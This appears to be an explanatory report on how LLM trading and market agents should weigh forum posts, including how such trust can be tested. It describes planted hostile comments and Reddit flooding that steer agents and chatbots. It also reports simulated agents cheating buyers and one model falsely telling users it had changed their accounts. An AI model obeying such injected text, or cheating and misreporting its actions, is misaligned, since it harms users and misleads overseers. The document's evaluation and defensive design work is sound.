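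Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning, had more similar remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference, so an owner can't make an agent act differently from the rest just by choosing another provider. This evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because they came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. Capable models may also react alike to a trend because that reaction is sensible, so the remainder isn't all error.

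### When every trader reads the same comments

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. LLM traders saw a slightly noisy estimate of this value and traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random.

The more LLM traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. When they made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scored highest of the three on the general tests but did worst here, because it traded most cautiously when it saw a gap between the price and the true value. The traders acted alike, which helped these markets because their shared information was good.

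In the next experiment, every agent also read eight comments in every round. With neutral comments, such as a remark that the company had beaten its earnings forecast, every order moved the price towards the true value. The hostile comments all claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. In markets with only LLM traders, the pricing error then reached five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and, below chance, 42% for Sonnet.

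Suppose the displayed value is 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that believes the comments estimates the true value at between 92 and 96, so it sells when it should buy. The same comments led it to trust them too much and the displayed value too little. Making an agent more suspicious is therefore not enough to protect it, because a liar can direct its suspicion at a reliable source.

These conditions were extreme. Every agent saw the same eight comments, which all agreed with each other and included an instruction as well as a claim. Ross and colleagues didn't test a mixture of hostile and neutral comments, and they ran each setting only three times. On a real forum, some posters would object. A reader that counted eight copies of a claim as roughly one source would also have less reason to give up a good estimate.

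### Herding in live markets

Agents herd when they copy each other's trades or beliefs instead of using their own information. The survey by Ren and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether LLM agents do this. In experiments at the US Federal Reserve, LLM agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

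Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade US shares at live prices for seven days in October. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, in groups of ten. For each model, one group worked in isolation, three each had a different kind of message board, and in the fifth the agents could read each other's published notes.

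Agents that could communicate sold together more often. The table shows the share of sales that came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock.

| Model | Isolated group | Four groups that communicated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53% to 91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40% to 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60% to 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62% to 71% |

With two of the models, agents that communicated also held more similar portfolios. Pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same stocks, excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. But similar trades don't prove that agents copied each other. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that couldn't read anyone else's posts. So to find out whether a forum causes herding, an owner has to compare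 its readers with similar agents that can't see it.

Similar portfolios made a group's results depend on a few bets. Two groups lost $17,418 and $19,748 on semiconductor shares, with every member taking part. But herding didn't always lose money, since a DeepSeek group with very similar portfolios was one of the two most successful. There was only one group for each combination of model and communication type, and seven days is too short to tell skill from luck.

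The posts seemed to influence trading slowly. Fayaz and colleagues compared agents that started too early in the morning to see another member's new post with agents that started late enough to see it. Seeing the post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase from it, but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Some trading rules took one to four days to spread through a group, so an owner who looks only at the trades made right after a post could miss its influence.

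### Moving a price with money or with posts

Manipulating a price by trading is expensive. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 ordinary traders and one very rich trader with a fixed, wrong opinion of what the shares were worth. The traders followed simple rules and were not LLMs. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price noticeably.

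In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to its money and to the difference between its valuation and the price. The price settles where purchases equal sales, which gives

$$\text{price error} = \text{share of money held by the biased trader} \times \text{its valuation error}$$

If a trader with 30% of the money overvalues the shares by 0.10, the price rises by 0.03. The formula gives the same result whether that money belongs to one trader or many. A free post that leads the holders of 60% of the money to undervalue the shares by 0.25 would therefore lower the price by 0.15. If readers believe the post, posting is a much cheaper way to move a price than trading.

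Well-informed traders in the simulation profited from the distortion, and their trades pushed the price back. Moderate herding, in which traders gave some weight to the market price when forming an opinion, hardly slowed this recovery. When traders copied the price completely, the error lasted longer and the price began to swing. Prices also stayed close to the true value when traders were stubborn, until they gave, on average, more than 80% of the weight to their old opinion and the rest to new information. Even a lot of copying or doubt evidently does a market little harm, as long as some traders still respond to the facts.

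TwinMarket, a stock market simulated by Yang and colleagues, had 100 traders who ran on GPT-4o and read a forum. The researchers replaced some of the daily news with alarming rumours, which they sent to the best-connected traders. Traders in this version valued the market 27.5% lower than those who got ordinary news. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.50 to 1.00, and prices fell sharply. Because the rumours replaced real news, traders had less accurate information to check them against. Rumours should do less damage on a forum that also carries true reports.

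### The flooding of Reddit

Companies already write posts for AI systems to read, a practice marketers call AI-engine optimization. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often. This gives companies a reason to promote their products there.

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a Reddit community for biohackers (people who experiment on themselves with supplements and drugs) said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been secretly flooding it with posts so that chatbots would repeat them. The moderators didn't measure how many chatbot answers had changed, but 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell University research in which as few as 13 words from a user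 were often enough to influence an AI search tool.

Reddit says its AI tools now remove nearly two million fake votes a day and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The biohackers' moderators went further in late May 2026 by banning new standalone posts about peptides and hormone treatments, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Chatbots had trusted such posts too much, which led to a rule that treats all of them as suspect. The ban stops the advertising, but it also stops honest users from starting a discussion about a treatment that harmed them.

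### Markets that buyers avoided

The clearest experiment on too much doubt is about services rather than forum posts. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, published in March 2026, Erlei and Meub simulated a market for credence goods, which are services, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1.

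Four buyers each had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big. Four sellers set their prices, then diagnosed each problem correctly. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while a full treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. A buyer whose problem was solved gained 10 minus the price. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Buyers couldn't tell which treatment they had received, so a seller could use the cheap one on a big problem and charge for the full one.

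Erlei and Meub varied the sellers' instructions and ran 50 one-round markets for each version. With no further rules, the results were as follows.

| Seller's instruction | Average price of cheap and full treatment | Sellers' intentions | Buyers who entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 8 | Always cheat | None |
| Maximise own profit | 5 and 7 | Always cheat | None |
| Care only about fairness | 4 and 8 | Mostly honest | None |
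| Maximise the joint payoff | 2 and 6 | Mostly honest | Nearly all |

The buyers were right to distrust the first two groups of sellers. At a full price of 8, a buyer who was always cheated would lose 3 on average, because the cheap treatment solves only half the problems. But a buyer would have gained about 4 from the fair sellers, well above the 1.6 for staying out, so the buyers' doubt kept both sides from a good trade.

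From the prices alone, a buyer couldn't tell a fair seller from a cheat. At prices of 4 and 8, if a share *q* of sellers is honest, entering the market pays off when

$$4q - 3(1-q) > 1.6$$

or when more than about 66% of sellers are honest. Buyers would have needed an estimate of this share, which is the same number a forum reader needs before acting on a warning.

Two further rules had very different effects. When sellers were liable for solving the problem, every buyer entered the market, since the worst a seller could do was overcharge. When buyers could verify which treatment they had received, they trusted some sellers too much and others too little. They all went to sellers without instructions, whose prices made the cheap treatment more profitable, and avoided the fair sellers, who were honest.

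### Recovery without honesty

When the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, buyers returned to the market. In markets with self-interested sellers, almost all buyers entered from the fourth round on. Sellers had cut their prices, but nearly all still intended to use the cheap treatment on big problems. Buyers had learned to look for a low price, but they had no more reason than before to think sellers were honest.

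Entering could still make sense even if a seller always cheats. If that seller charges only 3, the buyer earns 2 on average, slightly more than by staying out. In the versions where buyers couldn't recognise sellers from one round to the next, the four buyers together earned $160 over the 16 rounds, compared with $102 for staying out. When they could recognise sellers, their doubt turned into too much trust, and they kept buying even though they earned only $55.

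With sellers that had no instructions, recognition had the opposite effect and raised buyers' income from $103 to $184. However, these figures are weak evidence about how recognition affects income. If half the problems are big and sellers always use the cheap treatment, buyers and sellers together can earn at most 12 per round, but Erlei and Meub report about 15 for markets with self-interested sellers whom buyers couldn't recognise. Either some buyers got better treatment than the sellers said they intended to give, or more than half of the problems happened to be small.

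Erlei and Meub also compared the repeated markets with an earlier laboratory experiment on people. The table uses the versions in which buyers couldn't recognise sellers.

| Measure | People | Agents without instructions | Self-interested agents | Fair agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 3.95 | 4.37 |
| Cheap treatment for big problems | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 2% |
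| The same, when buyers can verify the treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Self-interested agents and agents without instructions traded about as often as people but cheated more. Verification made human sellers more honest but had almost no effect on the agents. Buyers also mostly chose the cheapest seller, so one dishonest seller could harm most of the market at once.

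### How doubt drives out honest participants

George Akerlof described the longer-term danger in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose half of all used cars are worth 1,000 to a buyer and half are worth 200, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay at most 600, so owners of good cars who want at least 800 stop selling. The buyers' doubt was reasonable at the start, but it drives out the sellers they wanted. Only bad cars remain, and the price falls to 200.

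The simulated sellers couldn't leave the market, but their profits suggest which ones would have left first. In the repeated markets without recognition or verification, fair sellers earned almost nothing (−0.01 per round) and those maximising the joint payoff lost 0.82, while sellers without instructions earned 2.04. Each market contained only one kind of seller, so nobody knows how the different kinds would have done against each other.

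The same process could empty a forum of honest posters. Suppose a forum has eight honest posters and two self-interested ones, with the error rates assumed earlier for warnings about S. If the kiosk agent can't check a warning, it acts on it only when more than about 69% of posters are honest. Writing a warning takes some effort and helps competitors, so honest posters may stop when nobody responds. If three leave, 71% of the remaining posters are honest and the agent still acts on warnings. If a fourth leaves, the share falls to 67% and the agent ignores every warning. The remaining four honest posters then have even less reason to write.

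### Agents that reject correct information

LLM agents can hold on to a wrong answer even when others offer the right one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) shows that models don't reliably both reject misleading answers from their peers and accept useful corrections. When all the peers agreed on one wrong answer, models that were already wrong switched to it in 56.8% of cases. Reasoning step by step made models less likely to follow misleading peers, but also more likely to keep their first wrong answer when every peer was right. An owner who has an agent think longer to reduce over-trust therefore risks more over-doubt.

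Resisting a group is useful when a model can answer correctly on its own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a unanimous group 10.4% of the time on tasks they could solve reliably, compared with 32% for people in a 1951 experiment. The models gave in more often on tasks that were hard for them, so the kiosk agent may be easier to sway on claims about S, which it can't settle by reasoning.

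Agents may also dismiss a good source too early. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) let agents choose between two peers for 50 rounds of delegated work. The agents usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Since they never tried the other peer again, they couldn't discover their mistake. A forum reader that ignores a poster after one bad claim has the same problem unless it keeps scoring that poster's later claims.

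Doubt can cost money even when it doesn't lead to a bad decision. Besides buying needless tests, the models studied by Chu and Huang bought too much protection against their partners and overlooked what they could have learned about a partner's reliability from ordinary cooperation. A general warning in the prompt can do similar harm, since it made Robinson and colleagues' models disregard good advice as well as bad.

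Fayaz and colleagues describe a case in which one agent made both errors. On October 6, a DeepSeek agent read that an attack in Kuwait had killed six US soldiers. It published this in its notes as new and gave it as a reason to keep its energy shares. A second agent copied the claim within two and a half minutes. A third found that the deaths dated from March and published a correction seven and a half minutes after the first note. The program showed the first agent this correction the next day, but the agent's notes still described a new attack at the end of the experiment. All the agents had instructions to treat each other's messages as untrusted. These instructions didn't stop the false claim and may have made the correction easier to ignore.

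### Signs of each error in an agent's records

An owner can check whether an agent trusts or doubts too much by comparing what it read, believed and did. Ren and colleagues suggest rerunning a past decision with and without the suspect item. If a trade disappears when the owner removes an unconfirmed post, the agent relied on that post. The owner should repeat the test several times, because frontier models in one study made the same decision on identical inputs in only 50% to 96% of cases.

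The owner should also estimate what each error costs. Trusting a single false item can be expensive. In a study that Ren and colleagues cite, altering headlines on one day lowered a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average. To find the cost of too much doubt, the owner has to list the posts the agent ignored, check which proved true, and calculate how much acting on them would have saved.

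| Where to look | Too much trust | Too much doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored beliefs | A large change after one unconfirmed post | Little or no change after several independent reports |
| Decisions run again without the post | The agent often decides differently, although nothing confirmed the post | The agent decides the same, even when the post was well supported |
| Checks | The agent skips cheap checks before expensive actions | The agent pays for checks that couldn't change its decision |
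| Corrections | A false claim spreads to other notes and plans before anyone corrects it | The old belief remains after a reliable correction |
| Timing | The agent trades in step with other forum readers, and more so than similar agents without access to the forum | The agent reacts days after competitors to news that was on the forum |
| Choice of partners | Most business goes to whoever has the lowest price or the most praise | The agent refuses profitable deals or never gives a rejected partner another try |
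| Profits | Needless purchases and switches, and sometimes one large loss after a false post | Few losses from posts, but empty shelves and missed sales that a true post could have prevented |

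## Measuring whether an agent's trust is well set

An agent's owner can use its records to find individual posts that it wrongly trusted or doubted. But many of the posts it read are never shown to be true or false, so the owner can't work out from the records how often it judges posts correctly. A team can measure this in a simulated market, because the team decides which posts are true.

### Setting up the test

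The kiosk market would make a suitable test. In each run, a rival posts one claim, for example that supplier S missed this morning's delivery. The team uses the same text in runs where the claim is true and runs where it is false, so an agent can't tell which from the wording. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models that had to spot lies regularly treated specific detail as a sign of truth. If the true posts in a test were more detailed than the false ones, models with this habit would score better.

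With identical wording, the agent has to rely on the poster's record, its motive and whatever it can check. The team should vary record and motive separately to find out whether the agent uses both. It could plant 200 posts as follows:

| Poster's record | Gains nothing from a false post | Gains from a false post |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 true, 10 false | 30 true, 20 false |
| Poor | 20 true, 30 false | 10 true, 40 false |

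An agent that believed every poster with a good record and nobody else would accept 70 of the 100 true posts and 30 of the 100 false ones. No agent can expect to judge more posts correctly from record and motive alone, so an agent that does clearly better has also made good use of checks. The test also needs some runs without posts, as in Robinson and colleagues' tests of good and bad advice, because an agent may switch suppliers for reasons unrelated to the posts.

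A test with only false posts would rank the wrong agent higher. Suppose agent A accepts 80 of 100 true posts and 30 of 100 false ones, while agent B accepts 30 true posts and 5 false ones. On the false posts alone, B scores 95% and A scores 70%, and an agent that rejected everything would score 100%. But B rejects 70 of the 100 true posts, while A rejects 20.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true posts from false ones from a general lean towards belief or doubt. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory treats an observer as reporting a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. On a forum, the signal is a true post and the report is the agent's acceptance of it. If *H* is the share of true posts the agent accepts and *F* is the share of false posts it accepts,

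$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The sensitivity *d′* is 0 for an agent that can't tell true from false, and rises as the agent gets better at it. The criterion *c* is the threshold, which is negative when the agent leans towards belief and positive when it leans towards doubt.

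For agent A, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524, so its sensitivity is 1.37 and its criterion is −0.16, a slight lean towards belief. Agent B has a sensitivity of 1.12 and a criterion of 1.08, so it is somewhat worse than A at telling true posts from false ones. It looked better on false posts only because it doubts almost everything.

If an agent accepts all or none of the posts of one kind, *z* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handles such cases by adding 0.5 to the number of accepted posts and 1 to the total. An agent that rejects all 200 posts then gets a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of 2.58.

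The sign of the criterion depends on what counts as a hit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), LLMs look for errors in other systems' work, so a more negative criterion means a stronger tendency to reject that work. Comparing criteria across studies therefore requires first checking what each study counts as a hit.

Sensitivity and criterion describe the agent, but the damage its errors cause also depends on the forum. The table shows the results of agent A's two acceptance rates on two forums.

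| Posts on the forum that are false | Accepted posts that are false | Rejected posts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 72% |
| 50% | 27% | 22% |

On the mostly honest forum, the agent can rely on what it accepts, but nearly three-quarters of what it rejects is true. The same agent therefore seems too skeptical on this forum and too trusting on the other.

A criterion of zero isn't always the right target either. If *q* is the share of false posts, *C* the cost of acting on a false post and *B* the saving from acting on a true one, the best criterion is

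$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{C}{B}\right)$$

For a warning about S, *C* is 40 and *B* is 260. If half the warnings are false and no check is available, agent A's best criterion is about −1.37. Agent A should then act on 98% of true warnings and 75% of false ones, because missing a real failure is much worse than switching needlessly.

### How well models detect lies

Text alone is weak evidence of lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 years of research on programs that classify statements as truthful or deceptive. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were true, about the same as agent A's 75%. LLMs did no better than simpler statistical methods once the researchers adjusted for other differences between studies.

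Even 74.4% may be too high for new material, because the programs did worse when researchers tested them on a separate dataset. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Accuracy is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. With 90% of statements in one class, the programs' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, which is worse than the 90% they would get by always giving the common answer.

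*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports 39,200 judgements from four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models read 700 hotel reviews, trial transcripts, interviews and opinions about friends. They were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements true. If half the statements were true, as the researchers intended, these averages imply a sensitivity of only about 0.24 and a criterion of −0.21.

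Instructions changed how often the models called statements true far more than they changed accuracy. Markowitz and Levine gave the models the principles of one of seven theories of deception. The models called 88.1% of statements true under a theory that says people are honest by default, but only 32.2% under one that treats a lack of verifiable details as a sign of lying. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories. An owner who tells an agent to be more suspicious should therefore expect it to reject more true posts as well as more false ones.

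Most studies find that language models are biased towards judging statements true, but the size of the bias varies. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which early models called 67% to 99% of statements true. In a later comparison, reasoning models called 59.3% of statements true and other models 71.0%, though the gap wasn't consistent across models. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that telling models to reason step by step shifted smaller ones towards answering "deceptive", while larger ones still leaned towards "true".

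Some of this bias may come from the answer words. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) points out that a model can tend to answer "Yes" or "No" whatever the question, and corrects its scores for this. In half the runs of the kiosk test, the team can ask whether the post is true, and in the other half, whether it is false.

### How models respond to pressure

The closest existing template for the kiosk test is *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond when a user disagrees with them. For each of seven models, the researchers first found up to 150 questions that the model answered correctly every time and up to 150 to which it gave the same wrong answer every time. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the first set and the right answer to the second, using the same kinds of pressure for both, such as claiming expertise,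 repeating the demand or citing a textbook.

The two GPT-6 models gave up a right answer in at most 25% of conversations and had sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek V3.2 and three small Ministral models had sensitivities below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. If the test had covered only wrong answers, Llama would have looked excellent at accepting corrections.

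Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. The models couldn't look up the textbooks, and the ones cited for wrong answers didn't exist. More forceful wording added little to the effect, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. A forum test should therefore include posts that cite a source the agent can't check.

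Basta and colleagues also tried instructing three models to change an answer only if a new check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When a user claimed expertise, Llama gave up right answers 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also corrected only 38% of its wrong answers, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also became more resistant to both good and bad corrections. Measuring only how often the models resisted bad advice would have made the instruction look like a success.

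The study's true and false challenges were about different questions, and the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. The kiosk test avoids this weakness because the same post can be true in one run of the simulated market and false in the next.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) presents KAIROS, a benchmark that varies peers' records separately from their current answers. Each model sees a history in which its peers agreed with it in 0% to 100% of past rounds, then a new question with their answers. When peers backed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-14B kept its own right answer 67.5% of the time if they had the poorest records, but 54.0% if they had the best. When peers gave the right answer, it corrected its own mistakes only slightly more often with the best records (72.5%) than with the poorest (67.1%).

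A good record made the model more trusting without making it better at judging the answers. If each change away from a right answer counts as accepting the peers' view, sensitivity fell from about 0.90 to 0.70 and the criterion moved from 0 to −0.25. The record measured how often peers had agreed with the model rather than how often they had been right, so a forum test should use their actual accuracy.

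Zhou and colleagues also ran their two-peer maths test with both peers wrong. The small model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 48.7%. A version that saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. A forum test should likewise include some runs in which all the posts are false.

Labels can change how much a model trusts its peers without giving it any useful information. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open models each saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.4% when an arbitrary colour label put the peers in the model's own group, and 4.2% when it put them in the other group. Because the peers were always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the 4.2% reflects good judgement or whether the models would also have rejected correct answers from the other group. The kiosk team should assign names and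 labels at random.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), models conformed far more when all six peers gave the same answer than when five did, so the team should also vary whether anyone contradicts the planted post.

### Doubting an honest warning

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' doubt about honest warnings. Four agents chose among three rooms with food and one that deducted a point, and only one agent knew which room to avoid. Food was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it, so the informed agent had a reason to keep quiet.

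Among the 237 agents whose informed partner acted honestly, Claude Opus 5 agents questioned the warning 84% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra agents 60%. Agents that voiced doubts entered the bad room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. Their doubts may still have been reasonable, because the agents didn't know that anyone had inside information, and informed agents behaved deceptively in 73% of all games. The comparison covers only honest warnings, so it can't show whether the doubters were better at spotting lies.

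When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the room, the share of honest games in which any agent entered the room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The prompt in a forum test should therefore tell the agent as much about what posters can know as its prompt in real use will.

### Checking stated credibility

The kiosk agent needs probabilities as well as yes-or-no judgements, because its threshold for switching suppliers is 13.3%, not 50%. To test these probabilities, the team asks the agent how likely each post is to be true, groups posts with similar answers, and compares the answers in each group with the share of posts that turned out to be true. The table uses invented results for 100 posts.

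| Stated credibility | Posts | True posts | Share true | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 8.4 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 8.4 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a true post and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

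The agent's Brier score is 24/100, or 0.24, where 0 would be perfect. An agent that said 60% for every post would also score 0.24, since 60 of the 100 posts were true. This agent can tell better posts from worse ones, but its answers are so extreme that its score is no better. If it had said 75%, 60% and 40% instead, it would have scored 0.219.

This kind of overconfidence is common and partly fixable. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) found an average gap of 0.22 to 0.27 between an LLM judge's stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap in this example is 0.12. The kiosk's program can rescale the agent's answers, but the team should work out the correction on one set of posts and test it on another.

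### Weight on advice and lost profit

When a post gives a number, the team can measure how far the agent moves towards it:

$$w = \frac{\text{new estimate} - \text{old estimate}}{\text{posted number} - \text{old estimate}}$$

Suppose the agent expects to sell 100 sodas on Saturday, reads a forecast of 140 and changes its estimate to 120. It moved halfway to the forecast, so its weight on the advice is 0.5. The best weight depends on how accurate each forecaster is. If the agent's forecasts typically miss by 20 and the poster's by 10, and their errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. If the two error sizes were swapped, it would be 0.2.

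For yes-or-no claims, the team can compare the change in the agent's log odds with the log likelihood ratio of the evidence. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 4.31 should move the agent from 5% to 18.5%. If the agent moves to 50% instead, its log odds have changed about twice as much as the evidence justifies.

An agent can adjust its trust in the right direction and still set it at the wrong level. Chu and Huang gave models 36 pairs of partner histories. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision as it should have in every pair, but chose the best action for both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one case, it bought protection it didn't need after a partner succeeded, and even more after a failure.

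The measure closest to an owner's interests is the profit an agent loses compared with an ideal reader, which knows the test's true probabilities and always takes the action that is cheapest on average. When the chance that S has failed is 18.5%, the ideal reader asks S first. An agent that switches at once loses 27.6 on average, and one that stays with S without asking loses 43.1. The team should use these averages rather than the actual outcome, because S usually hasn't failed and an agent that stays without asking will usually do well.

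Chu and Huang's benchmark measures both how often an agent makes the best choice and how much it loses when it doesn't, across 324 scenarios with three decisions each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the best choice less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash (90.1% against 93.2%), but on average it lost 1.2% of the difference between the best and worst actions, while Gemini lost 3.7%. Ranking the two by number of errors would therefore mislead an owner who cares about money.

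| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can the agent tell true posts from false ones? | Sensitivity |
| Does it lean towards belief or doubt? | Criterion, compared with the best one for the forum |
| How much of what it accepts on this forum is false? | Both acceptance rates and the forum's share of false posts |
| Do its stated probabilities match what happens? | Reliability table and Brier score |
| Does it move too far towards a post? | Weight on advice, compared with the best weight |
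| What do its errors cost? | Profit lost against an ideal reader |

### How many posts separate two agents

With 100 true and 100 false posts, agent A's sensitivity of 1.37 has a 95% interval from about 0.99 to 1.75. The test therefore can't reliably separate A from B, whose sensitivity is 1.12, although their criteria are clearly different. The next table shows roughly how many true posts and how many false posts each agent must judge for the test to detect a difference 80% of the time, assuming a 5% significance level and acceptance rates near A's.

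| Difference between two agents | Posts of each kind, for sensitivity | Posts of each kind, for criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 660 | 165 |

The team may need fewer posts if both agents read the same ones, because some posts are hard for everyone. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, compared two generations of DeepSeek on 526 shared runs. The newer one's bias towards acting was 0.27 higher (interval 0.14 to 0.41), while its sensitivity hardly changed.

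Running one post 20 times doesn't give 20 independent results. Basta and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the conversations about each question together. The kiosk team should resample whole posts in the same way, keeping all the runs of each post together.

### What could make the results misleading

An agent's stated belief may not match what it does. In Basta and colleagues' second study, models worked as customer-service agents that could change an account only for verified users. GPT-6 Luna, which sometimes abandoned correct answers under pressure, never changed an account without verification. Ministral 8B told 20% of verified users that it had made a change when it hadn't. The kiosk team should therefore use the simulator's log, not the agent's own report, to determine what the agent did. Asking for a probability may make the agent more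 careful, so the team should ask in only half the runs and check whether the agent trades differently in the others.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Casey and colleagues suspect that this would make their informed agents less deceptive than usual. An agent reading the posts might instead become more suspicious than in normal use, particularly if half the posts are false. The team can hide the planted posts among ordinary ones and repeat the test with only 10% false. The most convincing check is to compare the results with how the agent treated real posts that later proved true or false.

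An LLM judge that scores the agent may make the same mistakes as the agent. For factual claims, the simulator's log can replace the judge, as it did in the study of Arena emails. Where the team needs a judge, for example to decide whether a reply expresses doubt, Casey and colleagues offer a good example. They used three judges from model families that weren't under test and hid the senders' roles and the outcomes from them. Human annotators then checked 24 games and agreed with the final category 85% of the time on average.

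It is hard to tell whether a poster lied or made a mistake. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors for LLMs and concluded that none can support confident claims about what a model believes. A team measuring an agent's trust can avoid this problem by writing the false posts itself.

An agent that passes the test may behave differently months later. Ren and colleagues note that companies update the models they host, so an agent may no longer be running the model its owner tested. The team can learn little about such drift from short tests. Basta and colleagues found that models were nearly always most likely to give in at the first challenge, but their conversations lasted only a few turns. The team should record the model version and give the agent comparable sets of new posts at the start, middle and end of a simulated year. The agent should keep its memory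 throughout, because stored beliefs can also cause drift.

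## Forum rules that make honest posting pay

The forum's operator can change what posters earn from a post, while readers can only decide how to react to it. In the kiosk example, the rival gains 15 from a false warning and loses 60 from a true one. The operator therefore has to discourage false warnings and also keep rivals from withholding true ones, but most of the rules below address only false warnings.

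### Bonds

A bond is a deposit that the poster loses if the operator finds its claim false. Suppose a lie earns 200 and the operator catches it with probability 0.4. With a deposit of *B*, lying doesn't pay if

$$200 - 0.4B < 0, \quad\text{or}\quad B > 500$$

If the operator catches only one lie in ten, the deposit has to exceed 2,000. If it can also take back the 200 from the liars it catches, 300 is enough.

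The same rule takes money from honest posters who make mistakes. With the error rates assumed earlier for warnings about supplier S, about 43% of honest warnings are mistaken, because S rarely fails. With a bond of 500, an honest poster would lose an average of 0.43 × 0.4 × 500, or about 86, per warning. Catching more false claims allows a smaller bond but doesn't reduce this loss, because honest posters then lose their bonds more often.

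A bond gives posters a reason to check before they write. In the Arena emails, agents made most of their checkable claims without checking them first. Asking S costs only 5, but a poster can avoid both the 5 and the 86 by posting nothing. The operator could instead make the bond voluntary and use forfeited deposits to reward bonded warnings that prove true. A poster that has just asked S could then attach a bond at little risk, and one that is guessing could still post without a bond.

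### Warranties compared with ratings

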